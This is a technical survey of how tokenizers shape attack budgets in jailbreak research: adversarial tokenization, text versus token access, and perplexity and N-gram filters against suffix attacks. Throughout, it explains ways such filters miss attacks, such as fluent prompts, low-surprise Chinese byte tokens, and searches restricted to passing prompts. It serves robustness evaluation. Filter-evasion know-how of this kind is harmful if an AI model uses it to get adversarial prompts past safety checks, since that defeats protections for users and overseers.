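The number of token sequences that decode to a given text grows exponentially with the text's length. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10^267 of the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* The second count is equivalent to at least 887 bits, nearly three times the 299 bits in a 20-token suffix for the same model. An attacker who could choose the token IDs would therefore have far more ways to retokenize an unchanged paragraph than to write a suffix.

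The comparison does not measure attack strength, because all the alternative tokenizations encode the same text and a model may treat most of them alike. They are also hard to search. Geh and colleagues proved that deciding whether any tokenization of a given text has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a text in which each way of cutting a stretch of characters stands for "true" or "false", so finding a sufficiently probable tokenization would solve the puzzle.

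The result is about the most probable tokenization, not the most harmful one, but it suggests that testers shouldn't expect a fast method for finding the worst case for every text. They have to rely on partial searches, and a failed search doesn't rule out a successful segmentation.

### How well models handle unusual segmentation

Developers train most models only on canonical sequences. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether other segmentations confuse such models, using three models tuned to follow instructions and 20 benchmarks. In one condition they split the canonical tokens further at random, and in the other they cut the whole text into single characters. The table gives the average share of its normal performance that each model retained.

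| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Average performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller, but the effect varied considerably between benchmarks. Under random segmentation, Llama 3.1 dropped from 76.2 to 62.1 percent on a set of difficult science questions but improved slightly on two other benchmarks.

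Changing the default segmentation can also improve accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes *100 · 000 · 0*. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, and left the text of the questions unchanged, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

The ability to handle unusual segmentations seems to come from instruction tuning. Models without it tended to answer character-level input with garbled spelling, even when they had apparently understood the question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models treat the odd segmentation as misspelling and imitate it, while instruction-tuned models have learned to reply fluently whatever the user's style.

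The English results only partly carry over to other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) covers six tasks in 27 languages. Random segmentation lowered average performance by 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 percent for Qwen 3 8B and 10 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's loss is about twice the 12 percent that Zheng and colleagues measured, although the tasks differ and the multilingual study sampled from all tokenizations, including those that cut across canonical boundaries. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many tokens.

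They left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few alternatives to test. The number of ways to split a text therefore depends on the tokenizer and the language, as does the amount of text that fits in a 20-token limit.

### Distance between tokenizations

A tester needs a measure of distance to limit how far an attacker may change a text's tokenization. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an edit distance between token sequences from earlier work by Geh and colleagues. Inserting a token adds 1 to the distance and deleting one adds 0, so the distance counts the tokens in the new sequence that the attacker couldn't keep from the old one.

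Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into *Tok · ens*. The distance from this tokenization to *Tok · en · s* is 2, because two tokens are inserted and deletions don't count. The distance back is 1, because only *ens* is inserted. Since the measure is not symmetric, researchers who report a budget should state that it starts from the canonical tokenization.

This distance also depends on the tokenizer. Tokenizer A encodes *hath* as *h · a · th*, so changing it to *h · a · t · h* keeps two tokens and adds two new ones. Tokenizer B encodes it as *hat · h*, so the same change keeps one token and adds three. A distance limit of 2 would allow the character-by-character sequence against A but not B.

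Steger and colleagues treat the largest permitted distance *k* as the attacker's budget. For a simplified one-layer model, they derive an upper bound on how much the output can change, and this bound grows with √*k*. They also tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained on word puzzles, such as finding letters inside words. Its accuracy was 94 percent with canonical input and fell by about 30 percentage points with random segmentation. When a search picked the segmentation to cause errors, accuracy fell to 6.1 percent. Training on varied segmentations raised accuracy against this search to 69.6 percent.

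A model that performs well on average under random segmentation may therefore still fail when someone chooses the segmentation deliberately. Letter puzzles are an especially sensitive test, though, because their answers depend on the letters inside each token. Geh, Shao and Van Den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that segmentation alone can also change whether a model's safety training holds.

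### Text access and token access

An attacker with text access chooses a text *x′*, and the model receives *h*_M(*x′*). An attacker with token access chooses the token sequence directly. The distinction matters most for budgets that measure changes to the text. If the limit is zero edits, an attacker with text access can only give the model the canonical tokenization of the original request. An attacker with token access can still use any tokenization of the request, because they all decode to the same text. Budgets that count added characters or changed words don't restrict this choice either, since both counts are zero.

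A limit on the total number of tokens could rule out some of these changes. The fox sentence takes 60 tokens when split into single characters, instead of Llama 3's usual 15. But *peng · uin* has as many tokens as *p · enguin*, so a limit can't exclude every alternative. A threat model therefore has to specify whether the attacker supplies text or tokens, even if it also sets a numerical limit on the text.

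Ordinary chat services give users text access, usually only to their own messages. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has token access. Some hosted services also offer token access, so an attacker can sometimes bypass a hosted model's tokenizer. For example, OpenAI documents a completions interface for older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, that accepts a prompt as either a string or an array of tokens.

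Models sometimes write non-canonical sequences themselves, which adds a complication in conversations with several turns. *No More Retokenization Drift*, published by the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, gives the example of a model that writes *H · AVING* where the tokenizer would produce *HAV · ING*. If the software stores the reply as text and encodes it again for the next turn, the model reads different tokens from those it wrote. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training AI agents, reports the same mismatch.

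A round-trip check on a whole conversation could fail because of an earlier model reply, even if the attacker typed every user message. The reply's original token sequence is a legitimate part of the input if the service keeps the token numbers, but not if it keeps only the text. A tester can tell which case applies by recording the exact token numbers the model received at each turn, as *AdversariaLLM* does.

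Differences in access can also make a comparison between models uneven, regardless of tokenizer efficiency. If a tester attacks an open-weight model with token numbers and a hosted model through a chat window, the open-weight model faces inputs that could never reach the hosted one. To compare how the two would fare in a chat service, the tester should use text for both attacks and check every result on the full conversation. Token access is more realistic for testing what someone could do with a downloaded model, but that person could also retrain the model, which no input budget restricts.

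## Perplexity limits computed by a language model

Token limits restrict how much text an attacker may add, but not how strange that text is. Many adversarial suffixes are strings of unrelated fragments, which language models predict very badly. A perplexity limit therefore rejects any input that a chosen language model predicts too poorly.

### From filter to budget

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text *x* with tokens *x*_1 to *x*_n, the perplexity is

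PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) · sum of log *p*(*x*_i | *x*_1 … *x*_(i−1)) )

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 100 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as if each token had been one of 100 equally likely options. In bits, that is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits of surprise per token.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran one of the first tests of perplexity against adversarial suffixes. They generated about 1,400 attack prompts with GCG, a token-swapping attack, and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Of the prompts that no longer contained the search's dummy starting text, all had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90 percent were above 1,000.

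Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237, but "This film is goodd" gets 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so one extra letter would be enough to push the sentence over it.

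A classifier that used both perplexity and the prompt's length in tokens got better results, since a suffix makes a prompt longer and many of the false alarms were short. It still missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set; these jailbreaks read like ordinary prose.

A filter of this kind becomes an attack budget when a tester counts only the attacks that pass it. In the notation used earlier, the allowed set is

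*A*_M(*x*, *B*) = { *x′* : PPL(*x′*) ≤ *B* }

A perplexity limit doesn't depend on the original request *x*, so the attacker may change the request completely as long as the result is fluent enough to meet the limit. The limit also caps the number of texts the attacker can choose from. A sequence of *n* tokens with perplexity at most *B* has a probability of at least 1/*B*^*n*, and the probabilities of all *n*-token sequences add up to 1, so at most *B*^*n* sequences can qualify. This bound depends on the number of tokens but not on the vocabulary size. With 20 tokens and a limit of 1,000, the attacker has at most about 199 bits of choice, compared with about 299 for 20 unrestricted Llama 2 tokens.

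The definition does not specify which model computes the perplexity. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attack papers typically use the model under attack, while defense papers more often use one common model. Perplexity computed by the model under attack is called self-perplexity, and using it makes the allowed set depend on the target.

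### Whole prompts and windows

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested self-perplexity on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set each model's threshold at the highest perplexity it assigned to any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. All of these requests therefore passed without a suffix, but almost none passed with a 20-token GCG suffix attached.

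A filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss an unusual suffix when the rest of the prompt is ordinary text. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens with 12 bits of surprise each, which gives it a perplexity of 4,096 on its own. If it follows a request of 20 ordinary tokens at 5 bits each, the average falls to 8.5 bits and the perplexity to 362. If the attacker adds 80 more of these ordinary tokens, the perplexity falls to 72.

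Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which cuts the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejects the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the threshold. In the example, a chunk inside the suffix still has a perplexity of 4,096, however much ordinary text surrounds the suffix.

The windowed filter was harder to evade. When Jain and colleagues changed the attack to also favor low perplexity, it could almost always pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 percent of the attacks passed the windowed one. The outcome depended heavily on the lengths of the suffix and the window. Suffixes of ten tokens passed the ten-token windows 32 percent of the time, while those of 20 tokens passed 17 percent. Both lengths are measured in tokens, so they change with the tokenizer.

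### How testers choose the threshold

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 100 harmful requests, also sets the limit at the highest perplexity among its own requests, but uses a single model, Vicuna-13B, to compute perplexity for every target, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The limit is therefore a shared-reference budget, and the reference tokenizer is Llama 2's because this version of Vicuna derives from Llama 2.

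In the benchmark's first results, the filter cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna from 58 to 1 percent. The ASR of PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes readable prompts, fell only from 82 to 81 percent on Vicuna but from 76 to 15 percent on GPT-3.5. The filter applies the same test whatever the target model, so PAIR may have written less fluent prompts for GPT-3.5. Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed its service, since Chao and colleagues saw GCG's success on GPT models drop after they released their attack prompts.

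A threshold set at the maximum perplexity in a benchmark depends on one unusual request. A new request from the same source as the benchmark's 100 would have about a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding that maximum. Ordinary requests come from other sources and can trigger the filter far more often. Jain and colleagues measured this on AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter rejected.

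| Model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The same rule, applied to the same collection of requests, gave false-alarm rates that differed between models by a factor of four for whole prompts and more than six for windows. The tokenizer can't be the only cause, because Vicuna's whole-prompt filter rejected about twice as many harmless prompts as Guanaco's, even though both models derive from the first LLaMA and share its tokenizer.

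### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use much the same designs. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) scores prompts with GPT-2, a model from 2019, because commercial services don't reveal the token probabilities of their own models. Its threshold is again the highest perplexity among the original requests.

*Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's guardrail library, describes a similar filter. It computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt with a larger version of GPT-2 and rejects the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. The filter caught 49 of the 50 and wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of a collection of harmless prompts.

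NVIDIA's check examines only inputs of more than 20 words, counted by splitting at spaces. This rule needs no tokenizer, but a long Chinese text without spaces could count as a single word and be skipped. According to the documentation, the check is meant for English and can raise many more false alarms on other languages and on code.

The same library has a second check that can reject an input for having *low* perplexity. It divides the input's length by its perplexity and rejects the input if the result is above 89.79, which catches long, fluent prompts. At that threshold, it detected 31 percent of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flagged 7 percent of the harmless prompts. Rewording a prompt to lower its perplexity could therefore help it pass the first check but make it fail the second.

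*One Leak Away* (2025) computes perplexity with each model under attack and rejects anything above a fixed threshold of 150. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) uses Qwen 2.5 to score prompts written against Llama 3.1 and removes the 10 or 20 percent with the highest perplexity. After the 20 percent cut, GCG had 213 prompts left and each of three more fluent attacks had at least 1,038. The drawback of a percentage cut is that whether a prompt passes depends on which other attacks are in the pool.

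The limits of these filters are also well documented. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested perplexity filters on emails containing hidden instructions and reports that they detected an attack that produces unreadable text very well but detected one that produces readable text poorly. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded.

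For comparisons between models, this means that the tokenizer matters most for attacks near the threshold, since very fluent prompts pass under any tokenizer.

### Where the tokenizer enters

A tokenizer affects perplexity most directly through the number of tokens, which divides the text's total surprisal. Suppose two models each assign a 60-byte text a total surprisal of 120 bits, but one model's tokenizer splits the text into 15 tokens and the other's into 20.

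| | 15 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprise | 120 bits | 120 bits |
| Surprise per token | 8 bits | 6 bits |
| Perplexity | 2⁸ = 256 | 2⁶ = 64 |
| Bits per byte | 2 | 2 |
| Under a limit of 150 | rejected | admitted |

The threshold of 150 from *One Leak Away* would block this text against one model and allow it against the other, even though both models assign it the same probability.

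Long tokens make a token limit looser, but they make a perplexity limit stricter by spreading the surprise over fewer tokens. A tokenizer with long tokens could therefore make a model look relatively weak under a token limit and relatively strong under a perplexity limit.

Small differences in token counts can produce large differences in perplexity, because the number of tokens is part of an exponent. Baichuan2's tokenizer splits the suffixes from Nurlanov and colleagues into about a third more tokens than Llama 2's does. If such a suffix had 12 bits of surprise per Llama 2 token, its perplexity would be 4,096. The same total surprise spread over Baichuan2's tokens would give a perplexity of about 500, which is below the limit of 997 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

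Each window in a windowed filter contains ten tokens, so the tokenizer determines how much text the window covers. At the rates for Berlin's sentence about the fox, ten tokens cover 40 bytes with Llama 3's tokenizer and 33 with Llama 2's. Suppose a prompt contains an odd stretch of 12 bytes with 60 bits of surprise, and the text around it has 1 bit per byte. The 40-byte window then has 88 bits and a perplexity of 446, while the 33-byte window has 81 bits and a perplexity of 274. A perplexity limit of 400 would catch the odd stretch only with Llama 3's tokenizer.

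The amount of text in a window varies much more between tokenizers in some other languages. At the rates Serval measured, a ten-token window covers about a sixth of an average Khmer news sentence with Gemma 3's tokenizer, but only about one thirty-eighth with Mistral's. A window that small may hold just a few characters, and its perplexity depends more on how predictable the pieces of each character are than on how natural the sentence is.

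The tokenizer also determines which token sequence the model scores, since a filter normally uses only the canonical one. GPT-2's perplexity on "This film is goodd" therefore depends on both how unlikely the misspelling is and how the tokenizer splits it. Another tokenizer may split the same typo into tokens that were more or less common in its model's training data.

*Broken-Token* (2025) uses this sensitivity as a defense. Its filter needs no probabilities and counts characters per token, since disguised text tends to break into short tokens. If this count were used as an attack budget, it would depend entirely on the tokenizer.

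### Measuring surprise per byte

The simplest repair is to divide the total surprise by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(*x*) / (length of *x* in bytes)

Bits per byte equals log₂(PPL) divided by the text's bytes per token. A fixed perplexity threshold therefore sets a different bits-per-byte limit for each tokenizer. For the fox sentence, a threshold of 150 allows 1.81 bits per byte with Llama 3's tokenizer and 2.17 with Llama 2's. A tester who kept Llama 2's threshold at 150 would have to raise Llama 3's to about 409 to give both models the same limit for this sentence.

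No single conversion of this kind works for every text, because the number of bytes per token varies. A limit stated in bits per byte avoids the problem. In the 60-byte example, both models score 2 bits per byte, so any common limit gives the same result for both.

That example assumed that both models assign the text the same probability. Real models often don't, and measuring in bits per byte doesn't remove the difference. A model trained on more Chinese text will usually predict Chinese better and give it fewer bits per byte. If each target model computes its own score, an attacker can most easily keep a text under the limit when attacking the model that predicts it best. Two models can differ this way even with identical tokenizers, as the false-alarm rates of Vicuna and Guanaco suggest.

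A limit on surprise per byte also treats scripts unequally. A limit of 2 bits per byte allows 2 bits of surprise for an English letter and 6 for a Devanagari character, which takes three bytes. This makes it lenient for Hindi, whereas a limit on length in bytes is strict. Dividing by characters would remove this effect, but a limit per character would tend to be strict for Chinese, because a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter.

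### Adding up all tokenizations

Bits per byte still uses the probability of one token sequence. To remove that dependence, a program can add up the probabilities of every token sequence that spells the text:

*P*(*x*) = sum of *p*(*v*) over all token sequences *v* with dec(*v*) = *x*

The vocabulary of the toy tokenizers allows four tokenizations of *hath*. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/64 to *h · a · th*, 1/256 to *hat · h*, and 1/512 each to *h · at · h* and *h · a · t · h*. The word then has 6 bits of surprise with Tokenizer A, whose canonical sequence is *h · a · th*, and 8 bits with Tokenizer B, whose canonical sequence is *hat · h*. Summing over all four tokenizations gives the word a probability of 12/512, or 5.4 bits of surprise, with either tokenizer.

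The example exaggerates the usual gap. Real models are trained on canonical sequences, so they assign most of a string's probability to the tokenization their own tokenizer produces. Cao and Rimell argued in 2021 that researchers should evaluate language models on the sum over tokenizations, and found that it differed most from the usual score on text unlike the training data. Adversarial suffixes are very unlike ordinary training data, so the correction may matter more for them than for prose.

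Counting tokenizations takes little computation because all the ways to reach the same position in a text can share one running total. A program can't combine probabilities this way, because the probability a language model gives to the next token depends on exactly which tokens came before. It would in principle have to follow each sequence separately, and Geh and colleagues proved that computing the sum exactly is hard in general.

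Cao and Rimell estimated a text's total probability across all its tokenizations by sampling some of them. Another option is to add up the probabilities of only the most likely token sequences. This partial sum can't exceed the true total, so the perplexity computed from it is never too low. A filter that uses it may reject some texts that the exact calculation would admit, but it will never admit a text that the exact calculation would reject.

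Vieira and co-authors described a related method in 2024 that converts a model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next character. The conversion must account for tokens that run past that character. With the toy vocabulary, a text that begins with *ha* may start with the tokens *h · a*, *h · at* or *hat*. A text that begins with *hat* may start with *h · a · t*, *h · a · th*, *h · a · the*, *h · at* or *hat*. Dividing the total probability of the second group by that of the first gives the probability that *t* follows *ha*. Vieira and colleagues gave exact and approximate versions, and found that the approximate one was accurate with a moderate amount of computation.

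A character-level score would also allow windows of a fixed number of characters, which would cover the same text for every model. With either method, two models could still assign different probabilities to the same text. A filter could avoid summing over tokenizations by using a byte-level model, since there is only one way to split a text into single bytes.

It's debatable whether a filter should count alternative tokenizations of a text. Anyone with only text access can send just the canonical token sequence, so the target model will process that one. But a fluency limit is meant to measure how natural the text is, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it.

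### Equal false-alarm rates

Testers can also leave the perplexity formula unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each model, so that every filter passes the same share of ordinary text. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets its threshold this way for filters with ten-token windows, so that they flag at most 5 percent of unaltered responses. Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to pass 99.9 percent of ordinary text.

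Calibration would completely remove the effect of token count if the counts from two tokenizers always differed by the same factor. Suppose one tokenizer split every text into 1.2 times as many tokens as another, and both models assigned each text the same total surprise. The first model's surprise per token would then be lower by a factor of 1.2 for every text. Both models would rank the texts in the same order of perplexity, so thresholds that passed the same share of ordinary text would also pass the same attacks.

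The ratio between two real tokenizers' token counts varies with the text, so calibrating perplexity thresholds on prose can widen the gap between filters. If the models again assign the same total surprise to a text, and the fox sentence represents ordinary text, Llama 2's threshold of 150 corresponds to 409 for Llama 3, as above. The suffixes from Nurlanov and colleagues average 20.2 tokens for Llama 2 and 22.2 for Llama 3. The calibrated filters would therefore allow a typical suffix 146 bits of total surprise against Llama 2 and 193 against Llama 3, a gap of 32 percent. With a threshold of 150 for both models, the gap would be 10 percent.

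Calibrating in bits per byte would avoid this distortion, because the calculation does not use the token count. The filters could still make different decisions, because their models assign different probabilities to the same text. Two filters can each reject 1 percent of ordinary prompts without rejecting the same ones, and they can just as easily reject different attacks.

The threshold also depends on the ordinary text used to calibrate it. A threshold calibrated on English can produce very different false-alarm rates in Hindi, where token counts vary much more between tokenizers. A tester could calibrate separately for each language, but the filter would then have to recognize the language of a prompt, and an attacker can mix languages within a prompt.

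A tester must use the same scorer and threshold for every model, as in *JailbreakBench*, to allow exactly the same texts against all of them. The scorer can use counts of short token sequences instead of a large language model, as Boreiko and colleagues' does.

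## One N-gram filter for every target model

An N-gram is a run of *N* neighboring tokens. An N-gram model estimates a token's probability from how often it followed the preceding *N* − 1 tokens in a large body of text. Boreiko and colleagues built such a model and used it with a single threshold to filter attacks on ten chat models. Of the proposals to limit how unnatural an attack may look, theirs tries most directly to set the same limit for every target.

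### The case against self-perplexity

Boreiko and colleagues prefer counts to a language model's perplexity because counts are "LLM-agnostic, nonparametric, and inherently interpretable".

An LLM-agnostic filter matters most when comparing models. With self-perplexity, each target has its own filter, so a difference in ASR reflects both how well the models refuse and how well they predict strange text. Suppose a developer retrains a model on data that includes a lot of scrambled text, and its refusals don't change. The model now assigns adversarial suffixes a lower perplexity, so more of them pass the filter and the model looks less robust.

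An N-gram filter is nonparametric, so it has no trained weights. It computes each probability from a few counts, which can be unrepresentative but which anyone can check. A neural network has to extrapolate when it scores text unlike its training data, and an attack that optimizes against the network can exploit its errors.

The filter is also interpretable because testers can check its counts. When it rejects a prompt, they can look up the pairs responsible and see which parts of the corpus contain them. Using this approach, Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks relied on uncommon pairs. Some of these pairs were absent from real text, and others were typical of particular sources, such as Reddit or code.

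### Counting pairs of tokens

The filter works with pairs of tokens, or bigrams, so *N* is 2. The counts come from 1 trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of mostly English text from the Allen Institute for AI, split with Llama 2's tokenizer. If *C*(*a*) is the number of times token *a* occurs and *C*(*ab*) the number of times *b* comes directly after it, the probability of *b* after *a* is

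*P*(*b* | *a*) = (*C*(*ab*) + 1) / (*C*(*a*) + *V*)

The extra 1, called add-one smoothing, gives pairs missing from the corpus a small probability instead of zero. Without it, a single missing pair would make a window's perplexity infinite. The vocabulary size *V*, here 32,000, keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1.

Suppose *New* occurs a million times and *York* follows it 200,000 times. *York* then has a probability of about 0.19 after *New*, which is 2.4 bits of surprise. A token that never followed *New* has a probability of 1 in 1,032,000, or 20 bits.

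The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt one token at a time and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276. The overlapping windows avoid a problem with the separate ten-token chunks that Jain and colleagues used, which could split an odd stretch of text between two chunks.

Boreiko and colleagues chose the threshold so that 99.9 percent of windows from ordinary text pass. A smaller share of ordinary prompts pass, because a single failing window rejects the whole prompt. A 100-token prompt has 93 windows, so in the worst case 9.3 percent of such prompts would fail. The true failure rate should be well below that, since neighboring windows overlap by seven tokens and tend to fail together, but anyone deploying the filter would have to measure it on whole prompts.

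### What the threshold allows

The perplexity limit of 38,276 looks like a mistake because it is higher than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, 32,000. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of exactly 32,000 on any text, so the filter admits some windows that its own model predicts worse than uniform guessing would.

The limit still has an effect, because the bigram model does far worse than blind guessing on random strings. The average Llama 2 token occurs about 31 million times in a trillion tokens, so an unseen pair that begins with such a token has a surprisal of 24.9 bits. If all seven pairs in a window were like this, the window's perplexity would be about 31 million, or about 800 times the limit.

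In bits, the limit is 15.2 per pair, or about 107 for the seven pairs in an eight-token window. Three never-seen pairs use 75 of those bits on average, which leaves 8 for each of the other four, enough for fairly ordinary text. Four never-seen pairs leave only 2.3 bits for each of the remaining three, and five exceed the limit. In practice, the threshold is a rather generous cap on the number of never-seen pairs in a window.

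A bigram model scores each token using only the one before it, so a string of plausible pairs can pass the filter even if the whole makes no sense. Persuasive prose should also pass easily, as fluent attacks did in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

### Results on ten models

Boreiko and colleagues used 300 HarmBench requests to attack ten models, including members of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families. Some attacks optimize a string token by token, and others use a second language model to write a readable prompt.

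The filter reduced the strongest attack's average ASR from 89 percent to 0 percent. But this version of the attack was not adapted to the filter, and when the researchers restricted the search to prompts that pass, the average ASR reached 82 percent. The drop to zero shows only that the attack's usual output contains many rare pairs. For most requests, a search can find successful prompts with fewer of them.

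The filter lowered the ASR on Llama 2 from 82 to 63 percent, an unusually large drop. If the averages give all ten models equal weight, the average ASR on the other nine fell only from about 90 to 84 percent, so Llama 2's advantage over them grew from about 8 points to about 21.

A 21-point gap is too large to be chance. With 300 requests, an ASR of 63 percent has a margin of error of five to six points, so it isn't worth ranking models that differ by only a few points.

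Attacks that optimize tokens did significantly better than those written by a language model. This is a little surprising, since a limit on rare token pairs should favor readable prompts. Boreiko and colleagues also found lower success rates against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported.

### Equal success at different cost

On Llama 2 7B, Boreiko and colleagues compared their N-gram filter with one based on self-perplexity. The ASR was 62 percent with either filter, but the attacker's median computation was 4.5 times as high with self-perplexity (2.34 × 10^17 FLOPs) as with the N-gram filter (5.17 × 10^16 FLOPs).

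They read this as support for the N-gram filter, because self-perplexity increased the computation the attack needed without lowering its success rate. For a benchmark, this is a good argument, because a tester gains nothing by using 4.5 times the computation to reach the same success rate.

A company that defends a real service could draw the opposite conclusion. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) argues that making attacks take more effort could protect a model as effectively as making them fail more often. The idea comes from computer security, where experts rate a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. By that standard, self-perplexity is the better defense, because attacks on it succeed just as often but take more effort.

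Both attacks still take little computation, though. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the median attack would take just under three minutes with the N-gram filter and twelve and a half with self-perplexity. Real attacks run more slowly, but few determined attackers would give up over the difference. A factor of 4.5 is not unusual, either. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that some categories of harmful request took about five times as much computation as others against the same model.

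The total also doesn't separate the sources of the extra computation. Some of it may come from a longer search, which any attacker would have to run. Some may come from running a seven-billion-parameter model on candidates that are then rejected, whereas looking up an N-gram count takes almost no computation.

Because the target was Llama 2, both filters counted the same tokens. The experiment therefore compares a language model with a table of counts, but it can't show what happens when the filter and the target have different tokenizers. Repeating it on a Gemma model would be more informative.

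### Llama 2 tokens for every target

*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an earlier workshop version of the work, describes the measure as "neutral, LLM-agnostic". "LLM-agnostic" is fair, since the filter admits the same texts for every target model.

Calling this budget "neutral" is harder to defend. It uses the same reference for every target model, but that reference depends on Llama 2's tokenizer, and the choice of tokenizer affects which texts count as natural.

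It may also affect how easily an attack can find an admissible text. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Gemma 2 has 256,128, so at least 87 percent of Gemma 2's tokens must break into two or more pieces when the filter tokenizes them. For Llama 3, the figure is at least 75 percent. Swapping one token in an attack on Llama 2 usually changes two of the pairs that the filter scores, while a swap in an attack on Gemma 2 can change many more.

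This could favor either target. A long, familiar word usually contains predictable token pairs, which lower a window's average, so whole-word tokens could help an attack on Gemma stay under the limit. But an attack on Llama 2 uses the same tokens as the filter, so it can adjust its score more finely.

Llama 2's unusually large drop in ASR would fit the idea that whole-word tokens help the attacker. But Llama 2 was also harder to attack before the filter was added, and restricting the search may prevent more successes when successful prompts are scarce. To test whether the tokenizer explains the drop, somebody could recount Dolma's N-grams with Gemma's tokenizer, recalibrate the threshold and see whether Llama 2 keeps its advantage.

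Even a language model used as a shared reference can be hard to keep fixed. Chao and colleagues computed perplexity with Vicuna-13B in JailbreakBench, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives Llama-2-7B as the scorer for the benchmark's filter. The two models split a prompt into the same tokens but assign them different probabilities. A table of N-gram counts is easier to publish and preserve, which helps when people want to compare results years later.

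### Finnish, German and Chinese requests

The filter's rejection rate varies widely by language. When Boreiko and colleagues applied it to translated requests, it rejected 68.7 percent of those in Finnish, 29.0 percent in German and 0.0 percent in Chinese.

The result for Chinese is strange. Dolma is mostly English, and Chinese looks even less like English than Finnish does, so we might expect a filter built on Dolma to reject Chinese most often.

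The tokenizer is a plausible explanation, though this is an inference from how the filter works, not an experimental result. Llama 2's vocabulary includes fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. The tokenizer encodes any other common Chinese character as its three UTF-8 bytes, one token per byte. The first byte has only six possible values, and the second and third have at most 64 each. If all 64 values were equally likely, the second and third bytes would each carry 6 bits of surprise, far below the 15.2 bits per pair that the filter allows.

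Smoothing probably makes little difference here, because these bytes are likely to occur often enough in a trillion tokens of web text. If they were rare, smoothing could raise the surprise, because it adds 32,000 to every denominator. Few Chinese characters have their own tokens, so most pairs of those characters have probably occurred in Dolma at least once.

Finnish uses the Latin alphabet, and the tokenizer splits long Finnish words into fragments of several letters, many of which also occur in English words. The fragments are common, but many of the Finnish combinations are not, and a new pair that begins with a common fragment has a surprise of 25 bits or more. German has the same problem to a lesser degree, probably because the corpus and the tokenizer's training data both contained more German than Finnish text.

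Evidence from related tokenizers fits this explanation. *Broken-Token* cites a three-character Chinese greeting that takes six tokens in GPT-2. The first LLaMA's tokenizer, which Llama 2 also uses, splits Telugu almost entirely into bytes. If the explanation is right, the filter should pass nearly all Telugu requests and reject many in Hungarian, which uses Latin letters. With a tokenizer that has tokens for whole Chinese words, it should also reject some Chinese requests.

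The filter treats a Finnish text the same way against every target, so comparisons between models remain formally fair, but their ranking can still change. Suppose one model is bad at refusing harmful requests in Finnish and another is equally bad at it in Chinese. The filter would stop about two-thirds of plain Finnish requests and no Chinese ones, so the model with the Finnish weakness would look safer.

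### Later filters and versions without a tokenizer

Later work has adopted the goal of equal budgets more often than the N-gram filter. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks by computation and set no limit on fluency. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model, partly because outsiders can't calculate the exact computation inside a commercial model. The N-gram filter avoids this problem because it needs only the prompt's text. A tester could combine it with a limit on calls.

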